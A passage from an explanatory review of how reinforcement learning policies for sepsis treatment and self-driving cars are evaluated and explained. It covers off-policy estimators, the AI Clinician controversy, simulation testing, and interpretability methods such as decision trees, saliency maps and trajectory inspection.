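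Releasing code directly addresses the differences Henderson and colleagues found between implementations, and conferences have encouraged it. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019, when the organisers introduced a code policy and a reproducibility checklist. Annual reproducibility challenges also invite students and other volunteers to repeat published work. These efforts have made it possible to check more results, but a higher rate of code release doesn't show that more results are correct.

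There is less sign that researchers quickly improved their statistics. Four years after Henderson and colleagues called for more runs and proper tests, Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers still normally used three to ten runs and that many claimed improvements were doubtful. They argued that researchers have little incentive to use careful statistics, which usually lead to more modest claims. They hoped that conference requirements would help, and noted that the 2021 NeurIPS checklist included a question about whether papers reported error bars. Some recent medical work does much better. For example, Frost and colleagues used 50 seeds per method in their insulin study.

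The REFORMS checklist, published in 2024, is for scientific research that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions cover topics such as data preparation, uncertainty, and leakage, which occurs when training or test data contain information the model should not have. A careful answer to the leakage questions might have exposed the timing error in the sepsis studies. However, researchers who don't know their data are misaligned can complete the checklist honestly and still miss the problem.

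Privacy limits how far outsiders can check medical results. Many hospitals can't publish their records, and removing names may not be enough to protect a patient with a rare disease or an unusual course of treatment. Without the records, other researchers can inspect the code but can't retrain the policy. A hospital could run an outside team's code on its own computers and release only the results, but its staff would have to prepare the data and check that the results don't identify anyone.

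In driving, commercial secrecy is a greater obstacle. Outside researchers can't retrain Waymo's driver because they don't have its full training data, simulator or network. They can count crashes on public roads, but they can't tell from those figures how many versions the company trained or how much the versions differed. A regulator could ask for this information in confidence, including the results of the versions the company rejected.

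## Estimating performance before anyone is exposed

Before a doctor follows a new treatment policy, the hospital needs some idea of how patients would fare under it. The only evidence at that stage is records in which other people made the decisions. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate what the new policy would have achieved. Driving developers can run the policy in a simulator instead, but then they have to show that the simulator is accurate.

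### Reweighting old records

Suppose doctors gave a drug to half the patients in a given clinical state, and a new policy would give it to all of them. The treated patients' outcomes show what the policy would achieve, so each treated patient counts twice and the untreated patients are left out. Importance sampling extends this weighting to a series of decisions.

A policy's value is its average return over all the patient histories it could produce. Let P_π(H) be the probability of history H under the new policy π, P_b(H) its probability under the behaviour policy b, and R(H) its return. Multiplying and dividing by P_b(H) gives:

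V(π) = Σ P_π(H) R(H) = Σ P_b(H) × [ P_π(H) / P_b(H) ] × R(H)

The last expression is an average over histories that the doctors produced, which is what the records contain. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of every treatment and every response of the patient's body. The responses don't depend on who chose the treatment, so they cancel, and each patient's ratio becomes a weight:

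w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁) ] × [ π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂) ] × …

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢ Rᵢ

This method is attractive because it doesn't require a model of how sepsis responds to fluid. But the state must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and the analyst must estimate b well, a problem that *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) examines for sepsis. Small errors in b multiply across decisions. If doctors chose a dose 50% of the time and the analyst's model puts it at 55%, a weight built from 18 such decisions is less than a fifth of its correct size.

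Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V(π) ≈ Σ wᵢ Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate is then a weighted average of patients' observed returns, so it can't fall outside the range of those returns. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as the number of records grows.

### Eighteen decisions in a row

If a policy always recommends a single dose, any patient whose doctor departed from it even once has a weight of zero. In the sepsis task, a complete record contains 18 decisions. The table assumes that doctors agree with the policy equally often at each one:

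| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match throughout | Expected matches among 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 262,144 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 360 |
| 90% | 15% | 3,002 |
| 95% | 40% | 7,944 |

At 50% agreement, 20,000 records have only a 7% chance of containing a match. If they contain one, that patient's weight is 262,144, and the ordinary estimate is about +1,311 or −1,311 on a scale that runs from −100 to +100. The weighted estimate is that patient's outcome. At 80% agreement, 360 patients remain. If a fifth of them died, the margin of error on the death rate is about ±4 percentage points, too wide to detect the two-point improvement in the hypothetical sepsis trial described earlier. The bottom rows look better, but a policy that agrees with doctors 95% of the time has little room to improve on them.

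The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of patients:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 360 patients have equal weights and the other 19,640 have a weight of zero, the effective sample size is 360. Unequal weights among the 360 reduce it further. For example, if one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size for those 100 patients is about four.

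Analysts can avoid zero weights by softening the policy. To evaluate the AI Clinician, its designers assumed that the policy gave the recommended dose pair 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other pairs. Every patient then has some weight, but often very little. If doctors chose the recommended pair half the time and a particular alternative a quarter of the time, a patient who received the alternative once would have about 1/1,200 the weight of one who received the recommended pair instead.

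Frequent rewards help more because a stepwise version of the estimator weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. At 80% agreement, 51% of patients still match after three decisions, so the estimate for an insulin policy with a reward for every glucose reading can use some data from most patients. A survival reward comes only at the end, so its weight depends on the whole sequence of decisions.

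The problem is still severe eight years after the AI Clinician. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reports an effective sample size of 1.9 for its policy, out of 500 test patients. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The Q-network in the same comparison had an effective sample size of 1.0, so one patient's outcome determined almost the entire estimate. The paper also uses a second method that doesn't depend on the weights.

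A larger effective sample size doesn't prove that an estimate is good. Dutta, Liu and Tang argue in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* that researchers read too much into it and should move towards confidence intervals. The formula uses only the weights, so it can't detect a missing confounder or a bad estimate of what doctors did. Confidence intervals can also mislead when there are few matches. If five patients carry nearly all the weight and all five survived, resampling the records will almost always give an estimate close to +100.

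### Filling the gaps with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation uses every recorded decision, including those of patients who departed from the policy. It trains a Q-function as Q-learning does, but its target uses the dose that the policy under test would choose next, instead of the dose with the highest estimate:

target = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Averaging Q(s, π(s)) over patients' first states then gives the policy's value. The estimates vary far less than those from importance sampling, but the method extrapolates wherever the policy recommends something doctors rarely did. In the earlier example, a network's estimate for an untried fluid dose was 75 when the true value was 20. A policy trained on that estimate would recommend the dose, and a second network fitted to the same records might well give it a high value too. Frost and colleagues found that grouping records into wide time intervals can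 also make the predictions too optimistic.

Doubly robust estimators start with the model's prediction and use reweighted outcomes to correct it. For a single decision:

V(π) ≈ average of [ Q(s, π(s)) + w ( R − Q(s, a) ) ]

Suppose the model predicts 60 for the recommended dose. Half the patients received that dose, so each has a weight of 2, and their returns averaged 50. The correction is ½ × 2 × (50 − 60) = −10, which lowers the estimate to 50. With enough data, the corrected estimate is right if either the model or the estimate of the doctors' behaviour is right, but it can be wrong if both are wrong. Over 18 decisions, the weights still become as extreme as before, and if no patient's treatment matched the policy, there are no data to correct the model.

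Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed these failures on the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 clusters, then trained and evaluated a policy on each of 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted estimates spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than that of the possible returns. A purely model-based estimate was much steadier, at about 70, but with their discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 51 unless it also shortened their stays.

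A weighted doubly robust estimator made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but that advantage vanished under a weighted estimator that didn't use the model. The doubly robust method also gave fairly close median scores to the learned policy, the doctors' policy, random doses and no treatment. Because this evaluation could barely distinguish intensive care from no treatment, it can't validate a new dosing policy.

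Clustering can also bring back the confounding described earlier. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of two kinds of patient. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and the survival rate with the drug is 90% for the first kind and 50% for the second. If a policy gave everyone the drug, 70% would survive. But the analyst, who can't tell the two kinds apart, observes 82% survival among treated patients, because most of them are of the first kind. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove for single decisions that merged records guarantee a correct answer only if the merged patients all have the same weight for each action. Otherwise, data on more patients from the same source won't determine the policy's value.

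### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician had all these difficulties. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues counted how often each dose pair led from one of their 750 patient clusters to another, dropping transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then calculated the best dose pair for each cluster. Deep learning policies for sepsis face the same evaluation problem as this table-based policy.

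The designers used weighted importance sampling to choose among their 500 candidate models, then tested the best one on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. The policy scored 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the actual 17%.

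That score of 84.5 was suspiciously high. Even without discounting, it corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Discounting would make the implied mortality even lower. For the score to be right, better doses of two familiar treatments would have had to halve the death rate in a disease for which, as the designers noted, new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

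The link between survival and receiving doses close to those recommended is also weak evidence that the recommendations are good. The sickest patients tend to receive the most extreme doses, so their doses would be furthest from almost any moderate recommendation, good or bad.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted that in most of the 500 models in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently. Some very sick patients die despite good care, and those deaths lower the doctors' score, but a policy can avoid the penalty by recommending a different treatment.

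The critics didn't yet have the original code, so they rebuilt the method with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Their version also scored well, at about 40 compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours. The critics also objected to the original four-hour steps, because averaging could hide a collapse in blood pressure and make doctors appear to have given vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

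The designers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied a few weeks later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explained that the no-drug score came only from patients who had received no drugs and were the healthiest, so comparing it with the doctors' score was meaningless. They argued that their own policy couldn't be benefiting in the same way because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. They also said that the critics had tested a different model on a different group of patients and picked out one odd case. In 513 of the 750 clusters, doctors had chosen the recommended dose pair more than 5% of the time, so the policy wasn't recommending new treatments.

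The designers were right that the rebuilt model is weak evidence about the original. The critics also blurred the line between training and evaluation, since importance sampling was used to choose among the 500 models but not to learn the policy's doses. But the designers conceded a lot on the main point. If the method can rank giving no treatment above intensive care because it keeps only the healthiest patients, a high score is not enough reason to trust any other policy. Recommending more vasopressors doesn't rule out this bias, which depends on which patients' treatment happened to match the policy. The designers could have addressed this by describing the patients who carried the most weight in the estimate.

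Even if doctors choose the recommended dose 5% of the time, only one patient in 160,000 will match four such recommendations in a row. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's designers, had already found that a standard algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients because the records contained hardly any such patients who had gone untreated.

Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to treat anyone. The designers called it a proof of concept and wrote that the records provide little evidence about which was right when the policy and the doctors differ. Those are the cases in which a hospital would want the policy's advice.

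### Checks that researchers adopted afterwards

In January 2019, Gottesman and others, again including some of the AI Clinician's designers, published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. They told readers to ask whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients really contributed to the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future use.

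Simple comparisons are just as important. For *Position* (2024), a paper calling for a reassessment of the field, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on public sepsis data. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation method and the task definition. Under some combinations of estimator and reward, random treatment scored higher than reinforcement learning. This suggests that beating the doctors' score on such a test is weak evidence for a treatment policy, not that random doses are good medicine. A study without a random or no-treatment baseline may hide how weak that evidence is.

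Rhee turned the guidelines' warnings into a six-step checklist and applied it to three widely cited papers, including the original AI Clinician study. None of them reported fitted Q-evaluation, an equivalent model-based estimate, or the checks for confounding in the reward. Rhee derived the checklist from a single project and acknowledges it still needs outside validation.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Some recent papers follow much of this advice. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for instance, uses four estimators, including fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust method. If the estimates agree, they are less likely to reflect an error specific to one method. But all four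 estimators use the same records, so a confounder missing from the data could bias them in the same direction.

### A policy that mostly defers to doctors

Another response is to learn a policy that can be evaluated using the records. Lee and colleagues did this with PROP-RL, the standard procedure mentioned earlier for training and evaluating policies on hospital records. They applied it to loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, using 36,570 admissions to a Michigan hospital. Each day, for up to eight days, the policy determines whether to give the drug.

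The procedure repeats the training on ten different splits of the data and tests different ways of grouping patients into states. It also identifies states in which neither option makes much difference to the outcome, and the policy defers to the doctor in those states. Deferring makes the ratio π/b equal to 1, so those decisions leave the patient's importance weight unchanged.

The final policy had 60 states. It deferred in 36 and recommended what most doctors did in 22. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, which doctors gave about a third of the time. On 6,805 admissions from a later year, the effective sample size was 3,168. Without the deferral step, no candidate policy had an effective sample size as large as 10% of the validation data, and the researchers could not evaluate any of them reliably.

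The estimated benefit is correspondingly small. Mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, and the 95% interval for the reduction just includes zero. Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through one of the two disputed states, mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an effective sample size of 550. A rate of 2.2% among 550 patients is about 12 deaths, so a few more or fewer deaths would change the estimate considerably. Patients in the disputed states tended to have mild kidney problems, which may explain why doctors hesitated. If doctors gave the drug mainly to those with healthier kidneys, and the records didn't fully capture the difference, the drug would look better than it is.

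Lee and colleagues present the result as a reason to run a prospective study. Restricting the policy to two options and a few disagreements rules out discovering a radically better treatment, but it lets a hospital see which recommendation is new and how many patients' data support it.

### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

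In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients. The policy would have started it in 87%, usually earlier and at lower doses of norepinephrine. Using weighted importance sampling, the study estimated that the policy would score 31 points higher than the doctors on its reward scale, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In a separate analysis that adjusted for patients' changing condition, the odds of dying were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the policy's.

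The first of these results is based on few patients. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy recommended it, only 338 started it in the recommended hour. The study's counts suggest that treatment matched the policy throughout for roughly 8% of the outside patients, in more than half of these cases because the policy never recommended the drug and the doctors never gave it.

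The second analysis compares decisions hour by hour and so uses more of the data, but it is more exposed to confounding. In one of several tests for this, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked whether matching the policy predicted an outcome it could not have influenced, and found no significant link. They also calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result if it were associated with both matching the policy and dying by a ratio of at least about 1.46. That is not a high threshold, and either the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, which the records left out, might reach it.

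The result also depends on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9%, and the interval included no effect. With two-hour steps, or equal weights for the parts of the reward, the findings were no longer statistically significant. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care doctors, points out that the reward gives 1 point for each hour of survival and deducts 20 for death. A patient who leaves intensive care in good health after 24 hours therefore scores the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. The training method also did not discourage actions that no doctor had taken in a given state.

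The reviewers nevertheless favour a clinical trial with a doctor checking the recommendations, which seems right. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths, but they didn't test this way of timing the drug. OVISS gives good reason to start a trial, because it offers a specific hypothesis and evidence from many hospitals, but it doesn't replace one.

### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

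Driving developers can use old records more simply, by putting the new policy in place of the recorded car and replaying the other road users' movements. This works as long as the policy drives much as the human driver did. If it drives differently, the other road users still move as they did around the original car.

Suppose a recorded driver travels at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. In the replay, the new policy detects a pedestrian about to step out and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It stops after 2.5 seconds, having covered 12.5 metres. The car behind covers 25 metres in that time, because its recorded driver had no reason to slow down, and a quarter of a second later it hits the stationary car at full speed. The crash counts against the policy even though braking was the right action. In a closed-loop simulation, a following driver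 who reacts after one second and brakes equally hard would stop with 5 metres to spare.

Replay can also hide dangerous driving. If a motorist in the recording slowed down to let the human driver merge, the same gap will open for the policy, even if it cuts in without signalling. Engineers therefore can't assume that replay errs only on the side of caution, and correcting one kind of error doesn't correct the other. Replay is still useful for testing perception, and for short scenes in which the policy stays close to the recorded path.

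A closed-loop test can mislead too if its simulated drivers don't behave like people. An aggressive car will look safe if the simulated drivers always brake in time, and a good car may look too timid if they never yield.

### Making rare dangers common

Even a perfect simulation of ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes the usual alternative of testing cars in selected dangerous scenarios instead of relying on total mileage. These tests show which situations a car can handle, but engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs to estimate how often the car will crash.

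Importance sampling supplies this, and it works much better here than in medicine. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 merges, and the car under test crashes in 1% of those cases. It therefore crashes once in 10 million merges, and seeing 100 crashes would take a billion simulated merges. Now let the simulated drivers cut in dangerously in one merge out of 10. The same 100 crashes take only 100,000 merges. Each crash gets a weight of (1/100,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/10,000, and the estimated rate is:

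100 × (1/10,000) ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10 million

Doctors have already chosen the behaviour policy in hospital records, so a few patients can end up with very large importance weights. Engineers working with a simulator can choose a behaviour policy that makes informative events common and keeps the weights of those events small.

The weights still become erratic if every simulated driver behaves unusually at every moment, because the ratios multiply as they do for 18 doses. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., *Nature*, 2023) addressed this by using reinforcement learning to teach the surrounding cars when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Before training, Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from situations in which a manoeuvre could matter. In the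 tests, the surrounding cars drove normally most of the time, which kept the ratios for those moments at 1. PROP-RL gets the same benefit by deferring to doctors when the choice hardly matters.

The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulations of ordinary traffic. A 10,000-fold speed-up would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 27,500, although the comparison is rough because Feng and colleagues measured crashes and RAND's figure concerns deaths.

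Accelerated testing can miss dangers that its designers didn't think to make more common. Suppose the car in the example also crashes once in 10 million ordinary merges for another reason, perhaps because low sun blinds a camera, so its true crash rate is twice the earlier figure. The 100,000 accelerated merges would most likely include no such crash, and the estimate would stay at 1 in 10 million with a misleadingly narrow interval. Engineers can reduce this risk by running some tests that don't favour known dangers. Manoeuvres that are dangerous for one car may also be safe for another, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the test environment to the car under test.

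### What would show that a simulator is right

Engineers can check braking distances on a track, and they can also combine real driving with simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. This tested the car with real brakes, tyres and road surfaces, but still relied on a simulation of how other drivers behave.

A separate check should compare simulated drivers with real ones in the same places, including places the developers didn't use to build the model. The simulated drivers should leave similar gaps, and change lanes and brake hard about as often. The comparison should cover unusual combinations as well as averages, because crashes come from combinations such as a short gap and a distracted driver.

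A more demanding test is to publish a prediction before new software goes on the road. If the simulator predicts 80 hard-braking events in 10,000 miles and the cars have 200, the simulator is wrong in some important way. Developers can repeat this test with every release and learn which kinds of prediction to trust. Fatal crashes are too rare, even in a large fleet, for predictions about them to be tested this way.

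Medicine has a similar problem. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, the AI Clinician's designers reported that their model of patients predicted a mortality of 22.47% when it followed the doctors' treatment choices, compared with an actual mortality of 22.5%. The figures match closely, but the comparison only tests the model on treatments doctors were already giving.

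## Making decisions understandable to clinicians, engineers and investigators

An estimate from records or a simulator describes a policy's average performance, but the people who work with the policy have to deal with its individual decisions. A clinician may have a minute to decide whether to follow a recommendation, and needs to know whether it accounts for what is unusual about the patient. An engineer can spend weeks searching thousands of cases for the conditions in which the policy fails. After a crash, an investigator has to establish what the car detected, what it predicted would happen and why it didn't brake.

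A plausible explanation that does not reflect how the system reached its decision can mislead clinicians, engineers and investigators. A clinician may accept a bad dose, and an engineer may repair a part that was working.

### Reasons that lie in the future

A sepsis model makes a single prediction that staff can later check, and an explanation can point to the measurements that raised the predicted risk. A policy's recommendation also depends on the decisions the policy would make next, because Q(s, a) includes the rewards expected from them.

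Suppose a policy recommends no fluid for the next four hours because it would start a vasopressor after that. The patient's current blood pressure only partly explains this recommendation, since the policy might recommend fluid at the same blood pressure if no vasopressor were coming. If the doctor withholds the fluid and later decides against the vasopressor, the patient gets neither, and the original reason for withholding fluid no longer applies.

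Earlier treatment also complicates the explanation. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that a clinician choosing a treatment has to work out how past doses produced the patient's present condition and how future doses might change the outcome. The clinician usually has no agreed right answer to check the choice against.

### Rules and trees that a person can follow

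The most direct way to get a faithful explanation is to make the policy itself readable. Delphi, the sepsis system by Tao and colleagues, does this in part. One of its rules recommends a medium dose of vasopressor if mean blood pressure is low and lactate is high. For a patient with a pressure of 55 mmHg and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L, the system scores the two conditions at about 0.9 and 0.7. It multiplies these scores together and by its confidence in the rule, 0.8, to give the recommendation a support of 0.50.

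A doctor can check each of those steps. But Delphi then combines the rules with Q-values from a neural network, which the doctor can't check in the same way, and a language model writes the final explanation. Eight doctors rated Delphi's decisions 5.40 out of 7 for understandability and the original doctors' decisions 4.96. Those ratings measure whether the text seemed clear, not whether it described what determined the dose. When the doctors rejected a recommendation, the most common reason, at 30%, was that it left out key factors.

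A decision tree is easier to follow from start to finish. Here is an invented one for vasopressors:

- If mean blood pressure is 65 mmHg or higher, give none.
- If it is below 65 and lactate is 4 mmol/L or lower, give a low dose.
- If it is below 65 and lactate is above 4, give a high dose.

Suppose developers compare this tree with a Q-network on 1,000 recorded decisions. The last column gives the average loss when the two differ, meaning how much lower the network values the tree's dose than its own, on the AI Clinician's scale from −100 to +100:

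| Tree's recommendation | Decisions | Same as the network | Average loss when different |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 665 | 4 |
| Low dose | 200 | 160 | 1 |
| High dose | 100 | 75 | 0.8 |

The tree agrees with the network 90% of the time. Its total loss is (35 × 4) + (40 × 1) + (25 × 0.8) = 200 points over 1,000 decisions, or 0.2 per decision. Ignoring discounting, that adds up to 3.6 points over 18 decisions if the tree's patients pass through the same mix of states. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so by the network's estimates the tree would lead to about 1.8 extra deaths per 100 patients.

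Most of the loss comes from 35 decisions in the first row. Suppose these mostly concern patients whose pressure is still acceptable but falling fast. The developers could add a branch that gives a low dose if pressure has dropped by more than 15 mmHg in four hours. If this catches 30 of the 35 but also gives an unnecessary dose in 10 other cases, at a loss of 0.4 each, agreement rises only to 92%, but the estimated loss falls to about 0.8 extra deaths per 100 patients. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of what is lost by using a readable policy.

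VIPER, a method for extracting a tree from a trained network, gives priority to the decisions that matter most. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, describe the procedure:

1. The network plays the game, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program draws examples from this record, favouring states where the worst action would cost the most.
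3. It fits a decision tree to those examples.
4. The tree plays the game and reaches states of its own. The network supplies the action it would have taken in each, and the program adds these to the record.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the tree that performs best.

On the video game Pong, a decision tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score. An older method that treats all mistakes alike needed 7,967 nodes. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. On the harder task of controlling a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

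*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person can trace one decision through a deep VIPER tree but can't hold the whole policy in mind. Some of the tree's size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance.

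Even a decision tree too large to read can be easier to verify than a network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball in play. The tree scored perfectly, but a program that checks logical formulas found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one branch and then proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses. The proof depends on knowing exactly how the ball moves, and no equally exact model exists for sepsis.

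Step 4 is also a problem in medicine because it lets the tree choose doses. Developers who have only patient records can fit a tree to the recorded states, but they can't observe the states that the tree's doses would lead to. VIPER also uses the network's Q-values to decide which decisions are most important to copy, so it would give priority to copying an untried dose that the network had greatly overvalued. A clinician could at least find that dose in the tree and object to it.

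### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

When the policy remains a network, engineers often use a saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect the output. One way to make one is to blur a small patch, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the image. If the map highlights a pedestrian just before a car brakes, this suggests, but does not prove, that the car braked for the pedestrian.

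In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the policy's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental support.

The researchers then tested some of their own explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it. But its strength varied with the gap's position, so the program had not learned a general rule about gaps.

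In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers replaced the score with fixed, falling or random numbers, the program's results worsened by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. Moving enemies closer had almost no effect on the map, although nearby enemies had appeared more salient than distant ones.

These tests show that a saliency map can suggest a cause that an experiment then rules out. The tests covered only two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often this happens. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses separately.

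Driving engineers can run the same kind of test in a simulator by moving the pedestrian to the other side of the road or replacing the pedestrian with a bin. In medicine, researchers can alter a patient's recorded measurements, as *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* proposes. This is harder to do well because measurements depend on one another. If researchers make the blood pressure much lower and leave everything else unchanged, the record may describe a patient who couldn't exist.

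### Splitting a value into its parts

A saliency map shows which inputs affect a decision but not what the policy expects to gain from it. Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019, addresses this by learning a separate Q-value for each part of the reward. For the merging car, the total is:

Q(s, a) = Q_crash(s, a) + Q_merge(s, a)

Suppose the estimates at one moment are:

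| Action | Crash part | Merge part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Keep the same speed | −0.01 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The car accelerates because the better chance of merging adds 0.15, while the greater risk of a crash subtracts 0.07. An engineer who saw only the totals would not know that the policy was accepting eight times as much discounted crash risk.

Each part has its own update, but all the parts must assume the same next action:

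Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here c is the part of the reward and a* is the action with the highest total value in the next state. If each part used its own best action instead, the crash value might be based on stopping next and the merge value on accelerating, so their sum would describe a policy that no car could follow.

Breaking down the expected reward helps explain a decision only if the reward has meaningful parts. The AI Clinician's reward is based only on survival, so it can't be broken down this way. If a reward combines organ failure and lactate, a clinician could see that a recommendation depended almost entirely on an expected fall in lactate. The parts are still estimates, so an error in a driving system's crash estimate, for example, would carry over into the explanation.

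### Comparing simulated patients with the medical notes

Clinicians can also judge a policy by examining the future it predicts for a patient. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) tried this on their own copy of the AI Clinician, built from 20,090 intensive care admissions. Starting from a real patient's state, their program repeatedly chose the recommended dose and drew the next state from its model of how patients respond, for up to 20 steps. The team then compared five simulated futures with the patient's real course and medical notes.

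The researchers picked cases in which the policy either recommended far more aggressive treatment than the doctors gave or predicted a far better result. One patient was a woman recovering normally from heart bypass surgery. Doctors treating patients in her state most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, even though scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs.

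The recommendation depended on six patients who had received the aggressive treatment in her state. All six survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who had received the usual treatment. If the two treatments were equally effective, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. The method discarded treatments with fewer than five examples in a state, so it narrowly kept this one.

Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. The policy's state contained no information about the cancer. Every simulated future ended with him alive 90 days later, although no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have treated the cancer.

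Unusual cases chosen on purpose can reveal a fault but not how common it is, so Ji and colleagues also examined the full dataset. Among simulated patients who left intensive care alive, 52.8% were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. Doctors normally take patients off these drugs before discharge. The fault arose partly because long records were cut off after 20 steps and labelled with the eventual outcome, so very sick patients appeared to be discharged at that moment.

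The AI Clinician's designers checked their model of patients against averages from real patients, but averages can match even when many individual courses are implausible. Trajectory inspection is the most convincing of these methods for sepsis because it uses what clinicians know about how illnesses develop. It needs a model of patients, which Q-learning doesn't provide. If developers train one separately, an implausible predicted course may reflect a fault in that model rather than in the policy.

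### How clinicians respond to explained advice

Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four real sepsis cases on screen while thinking aloud. Each clinician treated one case without AI advice, one with a plain recommendation, one with a chart of the five most influential measurements, and one with a ranked list of alternative treatments. The advice came from a retrained AI Clinician, and the researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what most doctors had done.

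Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. The explanations didn't noticeably change how often they agreed with the AI, although they rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart. With only 24 decisions per display and a fixed display order, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

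Another problem was that the chart showed why the system had put the patient in one of its 750 clusters, but not why it recommended a particular dose for that cluster. One clinician couldn't understand why a low level of urea in the blood would favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the advice.

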